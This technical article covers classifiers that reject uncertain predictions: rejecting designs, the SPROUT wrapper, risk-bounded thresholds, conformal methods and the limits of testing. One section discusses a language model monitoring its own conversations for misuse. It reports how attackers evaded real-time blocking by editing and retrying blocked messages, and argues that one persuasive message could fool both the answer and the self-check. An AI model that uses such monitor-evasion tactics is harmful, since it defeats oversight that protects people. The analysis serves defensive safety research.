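High disagreement doesn't prove that a second classifier is useful. A coin toss disagrees with any two-class classifier half the time, and a system that rejected every disagreement would reject half its correct predictions. A double fault rate is also hard to interpret without the two classifiers' error rates. A rate of 1% is excellent if each classifier is wrong 20% of the time, but it is the worst possible result if each is wrong 1% of the time.

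With more than two classes, two classifiers can both be wrong and still choose different classes. A system that requires agreement rejects those predictions, so the double fault (the share of inputs that both classifiers get wrong) is an upper limit on the share of inputs for which the system accepts a wrong prediction.

### Nine ways to build a rejecting classifier

Khokhar and colleagues adapt nine designs from the engineering of critical systems.

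| Design | When the system rejects a prediction |
|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | The classifier's built-in measure of confidence is too low |
| Watchdog timer | The classifier takes an unusually short or long time |
| Input processor | A separate checker finds the input unfamiliar or corrupted |
| Output processor | The top probability is too low or the entropy too high |
| Safety wrapper | A monitor finds a problem in the input, the output or the classifier's internals |
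| Recovery blocks | Every classifier in a sequence is unsure (otherwise the first confident one supplies the prediction) |
| Voting | Fewer than k of the n classifiers agree |
| Weighted voting | Too little agreement, with more weight for reliable or confident classifiers |
| Stacking | A final classifier, which receives the predictions and scores of the others, is unsure |

The designs differ in what they can detect. A watchdog timer adds almost no overhead and can detect overloaded hardware or malicious software, but it does not catch most misclassifications. An input processor can reject a blurred image before the classifier runs, but it also rejects blurred images that a robust classifier would have classified correctly.

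The order of classifiers in a recovery block matters because if the first almost never rejects, the others hardly ever run. Khokhar and colleagues therefore recommend starting with classifiers that accept few errors, even if they reject many inputs, and ending with those that reject few. If the last classifier never rejects, neither does the whole system. Stacking is slower than voting because the final classifier has to wait for all the others.

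Khokhar and colleagues tested seven of the nine designs. They left out the watchdog timer because its results depend on the hardware, and the self-checking classifier because common software libraries don't provide one.

### Results on tables of measurements

Most of the classifiers in these tests weren't neural networks. Khokhar and colleagues used decision trees, two kinds of tree ensemble, logistic regression and naive Bayes to label rows of measurements as normal or anomalous. The data covered network attacks (CICIDS18), control system failures (MetroPT) and software errors (ARANCINO). The researchers left some kinds of anomaly out of the training data, and these made up 20%, 12% and 8% of the three test sets.

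A fully grown decision tree splits the training data until each branch contains only one class, so it gives every prediction a probability of 1. The output processor's threshold of 0.8 therefore rejected none of the tree's errors. On CICIDS18, the same threshold rejected 62% of logistic regression's predictions.

A random forest misclassified 12.3% of the inputs from CICIDS18. A safety wrapper that combined the output threshold with an input checker cut this to 2.5%, but it rejected 22.3% of inputs, and only 44% of the rejected predictions were wrong. The wrapper did detect errors, since rejecting the same number of predictions at random would have left 9.6%. On MetroPT, the same design rejected 99.8% of the forest's errors and almost no correct predictions.

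The forest's own score looks useless in these figures partly because of the threshold. In an earlier paper, Khokhar and colleagues also set a threshold from validation data, at the score that 15% of the predictions fell below. The table gives the random forest's residual error rate, followed by the share of inputs rejected.

| Check | CICIDS18 | MetroPT | ARANCINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% / 0% | 12.6% / 0% | 6.3% / 0% |
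| Output score, threshold 0.8 | 12.3% / 0.1% | 12.6% / 0.1% | 5.6% / 2.6% |
| Output score, threshold from validation data | 3.9% / 9.7% | 11.4% / 3.8% | 4.6% / 10.1% |
| Input checker | 2.4% / 23.1% | 0.1% / 12.5% | 2.5% / 7.9% |
| Input checker and validation threshold | 2.3% / 24.5% | 0.1% / 15.3% | 1.6% / 16.4% |

With the better threshold, 87% of the predictions that the output check rejected on CICIDS18 were errors, compared with 43% of those the input checker rejected. On MetroPT, the forest's score missed most of the errors, while the input checker caught nearly all of them. Most of those errors probably came from oil leaks, which were missing from the training data. In the later paper, an input checker rejected all the unknown inputs in MetroPT and the output score rejected none.

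The MetroPT result is hard to interpret without knowing how the input checker was trained. The checker classifies inputs as either similar to the training data or unknown, so it needs examples of both. Neither paper specifies where the unknown examples came from. If they included oil leaks, the checker only recognised a type of failure it was trained on, and it might do much worse on a new type.

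Input checkers also detect unfamiliar inputs rather than errors, so they can reject correct predictions. On CICIDS18, the later paper's input checker rejected 83% of the unknown attacks, or about 17% of the test set. The errors it rejected made up less than 10% of the test set, so the forest must have correctly labelled many of the rejected attacks as anomalies. Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, and they recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions.

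Stacking took advantage of this by training a final classifier, which learned that an input rejected by the other classifiers was probably an anomaly. It could then correct some errors rather than just withhold them. This worked because every unknown input in these tests was an anomaly. A rejected road sign, however, could belong to any class, and Khokhar and colleagues note that the method doesn't carry over to problems with more than two classes.

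### Results on images

Khokhar and colleagues used neural networks both to classify images and to check inputs. The images showed flowers, facial expressions and food. About a fifth of each test set was altered, with some images rotated or noisy and others changed to mislead the network.

Here the output score caught more errors than the input checker. Averaged over the three datasets, a DenseNet with an input checker rejected only 3.2% of images and accepted wrong predictions on 18.1%. With an output threshold of 0.8 instead, it accepted wrong predictions on 5.1% of images but rejected 32.7%, and the share with an accepted correct prediction fell from 78.7% to 62.2%. The selective risk, which is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, was still 7.6%.

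The published figures for the image checkers are not quite consistent. The input checker rejected 3.2% of all images in the main test, but between 83% and 99% in a separate test that used only unknown images. If a fifth of the images in the main test were unknown, it should have rejected at least 16% of all images in that test. The two tests may have used different unknown images, but until that is clear, the high rejection rates are weak evidence for the checker.

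Voting accepted the fewest errors overall, on both tables and images. It was much less reliable on unknown images, rejecting 90% of the altered faces but only 37% of the altered flowers and 25% of the altered food. So enough voters agreed on most of the altered flowers and food for the system to accept their prediction.

### How many accepted errors do models share?

Khokhar and colleagues also report how often pairs of these systems accepted errors on the same input. The table compares some of those figures with the rates expected if errors were independent.

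| Pair of systems | Residual error rates | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree and logistic regression, output checks | 10.4%, 8.4% | 0.9% | 6% |
| Random forest and boosted trees, same type of input checker | 2.7%, 2.6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| DenseNet and Inception, output checks | 5.1%, 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| AlexNet and VGG, wrappers with different input checkers | 5.6%, 7.0% | 0.4% | 4% |

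The measured values are averages over three datasets, rounded to whole percentages. If both systems made most of their errors on one dataset, the average overlap could exceed the value in the third column even if the errors were independent within each dataset. But it could be at most three times that value, and the measured values are well above this limit.

The random forest and the boosted trees shared more than 90% of their accepted errors. Both are tree ensembles trained on the same data, and both used the same type of input checker. About 80% of DenseNet's accepted errors were also accepted errors for Inception. These two models have different architectures, but both were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the same images of flowers, faces and food.

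Khokhar and colleagues describe the double fault figures for these systems as very low and consider this important for avoiding common-mode failures. The figures are low as a share of all inputs but high compared with the errors that each system accepts. Multiplying the residual error rates of DenseNet and Inception gives an expected double fault rate of 0.3% of images, about a twelfth of the actual rate.

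Rejection itself may cause part of the overlap. A threshold removes low-confidence errors, leaving misclassified images that look like clear examples of another class, perhaps to any network. Mistakes in the test labels would also add shared errors, because two networks that both classify a mislabeled image correctly are both marked wrong.

Weighted voting doesn't solve this problem. Khokhar and colleagues weight each system by the share of inputs on which it doesn't accept a wrong prediction. For the systems that vote on tables of measurements, these weights range from 0.90 to 0.98, so the least reliable voter counts almost as much as the most reliable. Even with better weights, a vote can't correct an error that every voter makes.

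### SPROUT

*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) presents SPROUT, a safety wrapper that works without access to the classifier's internals. SPROUT computes nine uncertainty measures for each input, and a random forest uses them to predict whether the classifier's output is wrong. The last column of the table shows each measure's contribution to the forest's decisions. The contributions sum to 1.

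| Measure | What it captures | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | How many of the input's values are outside their usual range | 0.03 |
| Maximum likelihood | The classifier's top probability | 0.03 |
| Entropy | How evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities | 0.04 |
| Bayesian uncertainty | Class probabilities from a simple statistical model of the input | 0.01 |
| Combined uncertainty | Whether a second classifier agrees, and how certain it is | 0.19 |
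| Multi-combined uncertainty | The same, averaged over several classifiers (three groups) | 0.39 |
| Feature bagging | Whether decision trees trained on different parts of the data agree | 0.29 |
| Neighbour agreement | Whether the classifier gives 19 similar inputs the same class | 0.00 |
| Reconstruction loss | How badly a network trained to reproduce normal inputs reproduces this one | 0.02 |

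Zoppi and colleagues ran eight classifiers on 33 datasets. They trained the judging forest on more than 13 million predictions from 29 of the datasets and tested it on the other four. The measures still needed training data from each new dataset, although the forest did not.

SPROUT lowered the residual error rate of every classifier on all four test datasets. The original error rates were as high as 40%, and all the residual rates were below 10%. The best result was for logistic regression on a network traffic dataset, where the classifier was wrong on 22.63% of inputs and SPROUT rejected 22.64%, including every error. On another network traffic dataset, SPROUT only halved a decision tree's error rate, from 14.8% to 7.4%. It rejected about 12% of the tree's predictions, and two in five of those were correct.

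In SPROUT, the measures that use other classifiers have a combined importance of 0.87, compared with 0.06 for the classifier's own top probability and entropy. This suggests that other classifiers provide information that the original score lacks. But the figures combine results from all eight classifiers, including decision trees, whose scores can be almost constant. The two neural networks tested were designed for tabular data rather than images, so the results don't show how much other classifiers would add to the softmax score of a good image network.

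The checking classifiers also weren't independent of the classifier they checked. In Zoppi and colleagues' usage example, they all learn from the same labelled data, so a consistent labelling error would affect all of them. Six of the eight algorithms that SPROUT wrapped also served as checkers. When SPROUT wraps a random forest, one of the checkers is another random forest trained on the same examples, which makes it nearly a duplicate.

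### A language model that assesses its own conversations

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has used self-checking to look for misuse since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

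Self-checking adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and can reuse the stored results. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the additional computation at less than 2%. A separate safety model that rereads everything can use almost a quarter of a system's computing power.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, not the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment finds. If the stronger classifier finds 90% of harmful conversations and self-assessment finds none of the other 10%, self-assessment finds only about 70% of the total (0.78 × 90%). The comparison can also understate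 self-assessment's performance, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment detects counts as a false positive.

The training makes the two models more likely to miss the same harmful requests. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic first trained the model on example assessments from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded priority scores close to the stronger model's. If the stronger model judges a harmful request to be harmless, the weaker one therefore learns to ignore similar requests.

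Misuse is rare, so even a false-positive rate of 1% produces many false alarms. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of them along with about 9,990 harmless ones, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and refers accounts with several serious flags in one day to its safety team. This grouping helps if false alarms are spread across many accounts, but a customer whose legitimate work often looks suspicious could still receive many.

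O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that the same weights produce both the answer and the assessment. A message that persuades Claude to help with an attack may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A small separate model understands context less well, but O'Shei argues that it is at least isolated from this influence. If the separate model reads the same message, the message could mislead it too, but the attacker then has to mislead both models.

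Anthropic's tests partly support this concern. When self-assessment blocked conversations as they happened, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. According to the news report, this was because attackers could see which message was blocked, change it and try again. The test therefore doesn't measure how much of the weakness comes from shared weights. Anthropic now uses the assessments only for later review, where attackers can't see the result.

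Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so its errors must differ to some extent from theirs. In another experiment, Anthropic removed examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data for the assessments, and the model still found most such cases, so it can draw on its general knowledge when it has no labelled examples of a particular harm. An operator who runs self-assessment alongside a separate classifier benefits from the differences in their errors, but has to measure how often both miss the same conversation.

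### Checks that use other evidence

A check is more likely to be independent if it relies on different evidence from the classifier. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile factory robot that must not collide with people. A simple monitor uses a laser to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and compares it with the robot's braking distance. It doesn't need to recognise a person, so wrong labels and misleading image features can't affect it.

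Such a monitor can't always replace a classifier. A car's emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal doesn't distinguish the two. If the monitor stopped the car for every obstacle, the car would be almost unusable. To tell pedestrians from vehicles, the monitor has to interpret images, which usually requires another neural network with its own errors.

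A car can check its camera's reading of a road sign against a map. Suppose the camera misreads 1% of signs and the map is wrong about 5%. If these errors are independent, both are wrong for 0.05% of signs. But roadworks can cause both to fail, because temporary signs are often dirty or badly placed and are missing from the map. If 0.3% of all signs are temporary signs that the camera misreads and the map lacks, both are wrong for at least 0.3% of signs, which is at least six times the rate for independent errors.

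## Proving an error rate for accepted predictions

Premise 2 of the argument for rejection requires a measurement on labelled data that links the threshold to an error rate. In the earlier example, the top 700 of 1,000 predictions contained 7 errors, so the designer could accept 700 predictions under a 1% limit on selective risk. But that 1% is an estimate, and it is probably too low, because the designer chose the most lenient threshold that met the limit in this sample, which favours thresholds that had few errors by chance.

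In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how often selective risk exceeds its limit with such thresholds. They simulated detectors with different error rates, chose each threshold from 200 labelled inputs and tested it on 5,000 new ones. When the limit was 5%, selective risk on the new inputs exceeded it in 49% to 73% of trials. To prevent this, the designer needs an upper bound on selective risk as well as an estimate.

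### Selection with guaranteed risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method for finding a threshold with such a bound. The method requires a trained classifier, m labelled inputs not used in training, a target selective risk, and δ, the maximum probability of a false guarantee that the designer will tolerate.

1. Sort the labelled inputs by confidence score and try the threshold that accepts the top half.
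2. Count the accepted inputs, n, and the errors among them, e.
3. Find the upper bound b by solving Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) bʲ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
4. If b is below the target, try a more lenient threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Halve the remaining range each time.
5. After k thresholds, keep the one with the most coverage whose bound met the target. (The published version returns the last threshold it tried, whose bound can be above the target.)

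The sum in step 3 is the probability of e or fewer errors among n accepted predictions if the true selective risk is b. A risk above b would make so few errors very unlikely. Dividing δ by k corrects for the number of thresholds tried. With 1,000 labelled inputs and δ = 5%, the search tries ten thresholds, and each has a 0.5% chance of a false bound.

The table applies the bound to the worked case.

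| Accepted | Errors | Measured risk | Bound for one threshold | Bound corrected for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 700 | 7 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

If the designer requires a guarantee, none of these thresholds meets a 1% limit on the error rate. After the correction for ten thresholds, the system would need 528 accepted predictions with no errors to meet that limit. With a 2% limit, the system can accept the top 600 predictions.

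The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selective risk is at most the bound. The guarantee assumes that the labelled inputs and the inputs in use are independent draws from the same distribution. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the method uses only their order. If they rank predictions badly, the system accepts fewer predictions, but the guarantee still holds.

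Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.1% and tested the resulting thresholds on separate images. With a 1% error limit, a network accepted 79% of CIFAR-10 images, and 0.92% of the accepted predictions were wrong. A ResNet-50 accepted 49% of ImageNet images with a 5% limit but only 26% with a 2% limit. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the method to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

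The published proof has a gap because it treats the ten thresholds as fixed in advance. The errors at each threshold determine which one comes next, so the search could reach any of about 1,000 thresholds. Correcting for ten is still enough if the true selective risk always rises with coverage, because then only one path through the search can lead to a first false pass. Zhou and Wang avoid the need for this condition by dividing δ by the number of labelled inputs. In the worked case, that raises the number of error-free predictions required from 528 to 986.

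*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid the correction. The designer fixes a list of thresholds in advance, tests them from strict to lenient, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. With a 2% error limit and thresholds that accept 600, 700 and 800 inputs, the first two pass and the third fails, so the system accepts 700 predictions instead of 600. The list shouldn't start with a very strict threshold, because too few accepted inputs would make the first test fail.

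A system can meet a limit on selective risk while rejecting nearly everything. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore guarantees a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage together. Yu and Liu split the data into three parts, one to train the classifier, one to supply the candidate thresholds, and one used only for the final test.

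### Conformal prediction as a rejector

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, outputs a set of classes instead of a single class. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build a two-class classifier that accepts a prediction only when the set contains exactly one class and rejects it otherwise.

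Suppose a classifier decides whether an image shows a stop sign, and outputs 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". A label's strangeness can be defined as 1 minus its output, which gives 0.1 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no". The designer compares these values with the strangeness of the true labels on 999 other images. Suppose 119 of those true labels have a strangeness of at least 0.1, and 9 have a strangeness of at least 0.9. Counting the new image as well, "yes" has a p-value of 120/1,000 = 0.12 and "no" has a p-value of 10/1,000 = 0.01.

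The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above a chosen level ε. With ε = 0.05, the set contains only "yes", and the system accepts that prediction. With ε = 0.005, it contains both labels, so the system rejects the image as ambiguous. With ε = 0.15, the set is empty, which means neither label fits well, so the system rejects the image as unusual.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set omits the true label with probability at most ε. It assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the labelled images and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. But ε is not the error rate of the accepted predictions. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so when the overall error rate is exactly ε, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive

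error rate of accepted predictions = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

With two classes, a set containing both labels always includes the true one, so if no sets are empty, all the errors fall on the accepted single-label predictions. For example, if ε is 5% and 80% of the sets have one label, 5/80 = 6.25% of the accepted predictions are wrong. With more than two classes, a set with several labels can omit the true one, so ε divided by the share of single-label sets is only an upper limit on this error rate.

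That result is exact when the system learns each true label before the next prediction. For a fixed set of h labelled inputs, a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ requires lowering ε by √(ln(1/δ)/(2h)). With 1,000 inputs and δ = 5%, the designer has to use ε = 1.1% to guarantee that at most 5% of the sets omit the true label. In the example, the limit for accepted predictions is still 5/80, or 6.25%. The paper's formula uses the lowered ε instead, which would give a limit of only 1.4% and doesn't follow from the paper's argument.

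### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the idea from missed labels to other losses. The loss must be bounded and must never increase when the designer makes the system more cautious. An accepted error meets this condition if it counts as 1 and everything else as 0, because a higher threshold can only remove accepted errors. The method picks the most lenient threshold that satisfies

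(accepted errors among the n labelled inputs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the data are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new input, which for this loss is the residual error rate, is at most α. With 1,000 labelled inputs and α = 1%, the system can accept predictions until it reaches 9 errors, which in the worked case happens after between 700 and 800 predictions.

The same method fails for selective risk, which can rise when the threshold rises. For example, if the highest-scoring prediction is an error, the strictest threshold that accepts anything has a selective risk of 100%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that an approximate guarantee is still possible if removing one labelled input barely moves the threshold. If K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the sorted list, the limit on selective risk rises above α by 2(1 − α) ×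 E[K]/(n + 1) for α below a half. With α = 1%, n = 1,000 and an average K of 5, the limit rises from 1% to 2%. The derivation requires dividing this increase by coverage, which the published result omits, so at 70% coverage the limit is 2.4% rather than 2%.

In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) prove separate guarantees for the expected loss over all inputs and for the average loss per accepted prediction. To keep the first at or below a limit α, they use the labelled data to compute a non-negative number E for each new input such that the expected value of E × loss is at most 1. The system accepts the prediction if E is at least 1/α. Since α × E is then at least 1, the loss from an accepted prediction is at most α × E × loss, which has an expected value of at most α. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) adds a second threshold that sets the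 size of the prediction set, which suits users who can work with a short list of classes.

The three main guarantees differ in what they promise.

| Method | Assumption | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Independent draws from one distribution | With probability at least 1 − δ, selective risk is at most the bound |
| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable data | The set omits the true label with probability at most ε |
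| Conformal risk control | Exchangeable data and a bounded loss that never rises with caution | The expected loss is at most α |

The probability and the expected loss in the last two rows are averages over both the labelled data and the new input, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. The average can therefore meet a 1% limit even if one manufacturer's labelled sample gives a threshold with a 2% error rate and another's gives a threshold with almost no errors. Huang compared this kind of guarantee with one that holds with high probability, using software that outlines tumours. The test allowed a method to exceed the risk limit in at most 20% of draws, and the method that controls only the average exceeded it more often than that. A manufacturer with one sample and one product needs the guarantee that holds with high probability.

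### Averages, groups and single inputs

All these guarantees average over inputs, so the error rate can be much higher for some groups than for others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested rejection on five datasets of images and text in which networks tend to learn misleading features. In one dataset of chest X-rays, for example, many patients with fluid around the lung already have a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be waiting for a diagnosis.

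Rejection improved average accuracy on all five datasets but widened the accuracy gaps between groups. On a dataset of sentence pairs, rejecting half the inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system rejected more inputs.

Rejecting uncertain predictions can lower the accuracy of those accepted, because a threshold removes the predictions closest to the boundary between classes, whether they are right or wrong. A prediction's margin is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Suppose the margins in one group follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and those in another have a mean of −0.5 and the same standard deviation. If the system accepts only predictions with a confidence of at least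 1, accuracy rises from 93% to 99% in the first group but falls from 31% to 18% in the second. Jones and colleagues prove that for many symmetric distributions, including this one, rejection helps groups with an accuracy above 50% and harms those below it. When they trained networks to have similar accuracy in every group, rejection helped all the groups, but this training requires group labels.

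Zhou and Wang found similar gaps in 2026 with a detector of AI-generated images. They set one threshold to keep the average share of fakes among accepted images below 20%. The share was at most 2% for two of the image generators but 23% to 30% for two others.

A designer can guarantee a limit for each group by testing every group separately. Showing at 95% confidence that selective risk is below 0.1% in all ten groups requires 5,296 accepted predictions per group, or 52,960 in total, with no errors. The designer also has to identify the groups beforehand.

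No amount of testing can guarantee a low chance of error for every single input without further assumptions, such as that similar inputs have similar chances of error. Suppose that in one world, every image has a 1% chance of being misclassified. In another, a random 1% of images are certain to be misclassified and the rest are certain to be classified correctly. If no image occurs twice, test results from the two worlds look the same, so testing can't rule out that a particular accepted image is certain to be misclassified.

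### How many test cases a limit requires

Once the threshold is fixed, a final test needs no correction for multiple attempts. If the true selective risk is r, the chance of n accepted predictions without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ. The designer can reject the possibility that r is at or above the limit, at 95% confidence, when this chance is at most 5% for r equal to the limit:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

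Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate on accepted predictions is below 0.1% requires 2,995 accepted test cases without an error. Showing that it is below 0.01% requires 29,956. If the classifier accepts 60.5% of inputs, it has to process about 4,950 to accept 2,995, but only the accepted ones need labels.

One error raises the first figure from 2,995 to 4,742, and two errors raise it to about 6,300. The designer has to choose the test size in advance, because extending the test after finding an error gives the classifier a second chance to pass. If its selective risk is exactly 0.1%, planning for 2,995 cases and extending the test to 4,742 after one error raises the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

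A classifier that meets the limit can still fail such a test, and often does. With a selective risk of 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of making no errors on 2,995 accepted cases. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. Label mistakes make passing harder, since wrong labels on 0.1% of the accepted cases would add about three apparent errors.

A retrained classifier needs a new test, because the guarantee applies only to the version the designer tested. Retraining can leave average accuracy unchanged but shift errors to inputs that the old version classified correctly, and those errors can score above the threshold. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) explicitly assumes that the model stays fixed. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a system for checking answers to mathematics problems.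 Its guarantee covers the whole frozen pipeline, so a change to any step would invalidate the guarantee.

Developers can reuse the old test cases only if the results on them did not influence the retraining. Suppose developers try 20 versions on the same test and release one that passes. If each version has a selective risk of exactly 0.1% and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

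### What testing alone can't show

In 1993 two papers argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates that people expect of the most critical software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered limits such as one failure per billion hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets that limit, testers have to run it for about 3 billion hours (340,000 years) without a failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 34 years.

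Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument with Bayesian statistics. Suppose an assessor has no information about a system's failure rate, treats every rate as equally plausible, and then sees the system run for t hours without a failure. The chance that it runs for another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After one failure-free year, the chance of a second is 50%, and being 99% sure of the next year takes 99 failure-free years. To justify a much stronger claim after a feasible test, the assessor has to start with strong beliefs about the system's reliability and have separate evidence for them.

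One reply is that classifiers are easier to test than flight software because computers can process images much faster than a camera records them. A test could therefore include 3 million accepted cases, enough to show a selective risk below one in a million. But someone has to label those images with almost no mistakes. Simulated images come with labels, but the result applies only to the simulator unless the designer shows that real roads produce errors at the same rate.

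Another reply is that the classifier doesn't have to meet the limit alone. Two components that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli rejected this argument because confirming independence at such low rates takes as much testing as confirming the low rate directly. The shared errors described in the previous section support their objection.

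Littlewood and John Rushby offered a better answer in 2012 for systems that pair a complex component with one simple enough that it may have no faults. The chance that both fail on an input is at most the failure rate of the complex component multiplied by the probability that the simple one contains any fault. If these are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the chance is at most 1 in 100,000, even if the failures are not independent. The second number is a judgement based on proofs and design reviews. Such a judgement could be reasonable for a program that compares a laser distance with a braking distance, but hardly for a second neural network. Testing can therefore support a moderate limit on the classifier's error rate, while a much stricter limit for the whole system depends on simpler components.

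### When the inputs change

All three guarantees assume that the labelled inputs represent the inputs the classifier receives in use, so they no longer hold under distribution shift. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, house numbers made up 1% of the inputs but added 0.8 percentage points to the selective risk, which is eight times a limit of 0.1%.

Zhou and Wang tested this with six simulated groups of inputs. When all six groups appeared in both the labelled data and the test data, thresholds based on an exact bound let the error rate exceed its limit in at most 1% of trials. When three groups supplied the labelled data and the other three the test data, this happened in 11% to 30% of trials, more than the 10% allowed by δ. With real AI-generated images, the outcome depended on which generators were missing from the labelled data. A threshold with a 20% limit never failed when the test images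 included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed when they included all three.

Zhou and Wang also computed a separate threshold for each labelled group and used the strictest one. In the simulation with a 10% limit, this reduced failures from 27% to 1% of trials, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. The method offers no guarantee for a new group that is harder than all the labelled ones.

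Weighted methods can restore a guarantee under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps the same chance of each label. Each labelled input gets a weight equal to its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the labelled data. In the earlier example with 500 daylight and 190 night images, 28% of the data are night images. If half the inputs in winter are night images, each night image gets a weight of 1.8 and each daylight image 0.69. The estimated error rate then rises from 20% to the correct 35.5%. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, so the 690 images give only about the same precision as 550 unweighted ones. If the labelled data contain no images of snow, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

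Bai and Jin extend their guarantees to covariate shift. Yu and Liu don't claim that their joint guarantee holds under such shift, and they point out that existing weighted methods mostly control the loss over all inputs rather than selective risk. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) also covers more general changes by giving more weight to labelled inputs that are recent or similar to the new one. Its guarantee weakens as the distance between the old and new distributions grows, and the designer usually doesn't know that distance.

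Online methods adjust the threshold during use. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced this approach for conformal prediction in 2021, and a version for rejection would update the threshold θ after each input:

θ_new = θ_old + γ(a − α),

where a is 1 after an accepted error and 0 otherwise, α is the limit on the residual error rate, and γ is the step size. An accepted error raises the threshold, and every other outcome lowers it slightly. For scores between 0 and 1, θ can never exceed 1 + γ, because the system rejects everything once θ is above 1. Adding up the updates over T inputs shows that the residual error rate is at most α + (1 + γ)/(γT). With α = 0.1%, γ = 0.01 and a million inputs, that is 0.11%, even if the distribution changes or an attacker chooses the inputs.

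This guarantee applies only to the long-run average. If the threshold is 0.9 and a new kind of sign produces errors with scores of 0.999, the system accepts about ten of them before it starts to reject them. The system also needs feedback on whether each accepted prediction was right. Users can give a spam filter this feedback, but when a car misreads a stop sign, the only feedback may be a collision, or there may be none.

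## Requirements for a safety component that can reject

A designer can turn the five premises of the argument for rejection into requirements that an inspector can check.

1. Set a limit on the residual error rate for each kind of error that can cause harm. Ferreira and colleagues point out that mistaking a tree for a street lamp might not change what a car does, whereas missing a pedestrian can be fatal. An average over all errors hides this difference.
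2. Set a separate limit on rejections, because a system that rejects everything meets any limit on errors. The limit should also apply to each important class. When Scholz and colleagues used a second network to screen pictures of clothing, the system still accepted 942 of the 965 trousers that the classifier recognised, but only 79 of the 742 coats.
3. Choose the threshold for each classifier from labelled data, since a threshold that suits one classifier may reject almost nothing from another.
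4. Include a check that uses more than the classifier's own score, since overconfident errors pass any usable threshold.
5. Give the check a deadline, and treat a late answer as a rejection. If one run of a network takes 20 milliseconds, the 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout take a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.
6. Repeat the tests after retraining and after any change of camera, processor or place of use. Even a watchdog timer needs new limits after a hardware update, as Khokhar and colleagues note, because the normal running time changes.
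7. Monitor rejections in use, and check a sample of the accepted predictions as well.
8. Test the fallback, which is what the system does after a rejection, under the conditions in which rejections occur.

The limits in the first two requirements depend on how much harm the whole system may cause, so they can't come from the classifier's test results.

### From dangerous failures to permitted errors

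IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a function is needed at most once a year, the standard limits the probability that it fails dangerously when needed. For functions needed more often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
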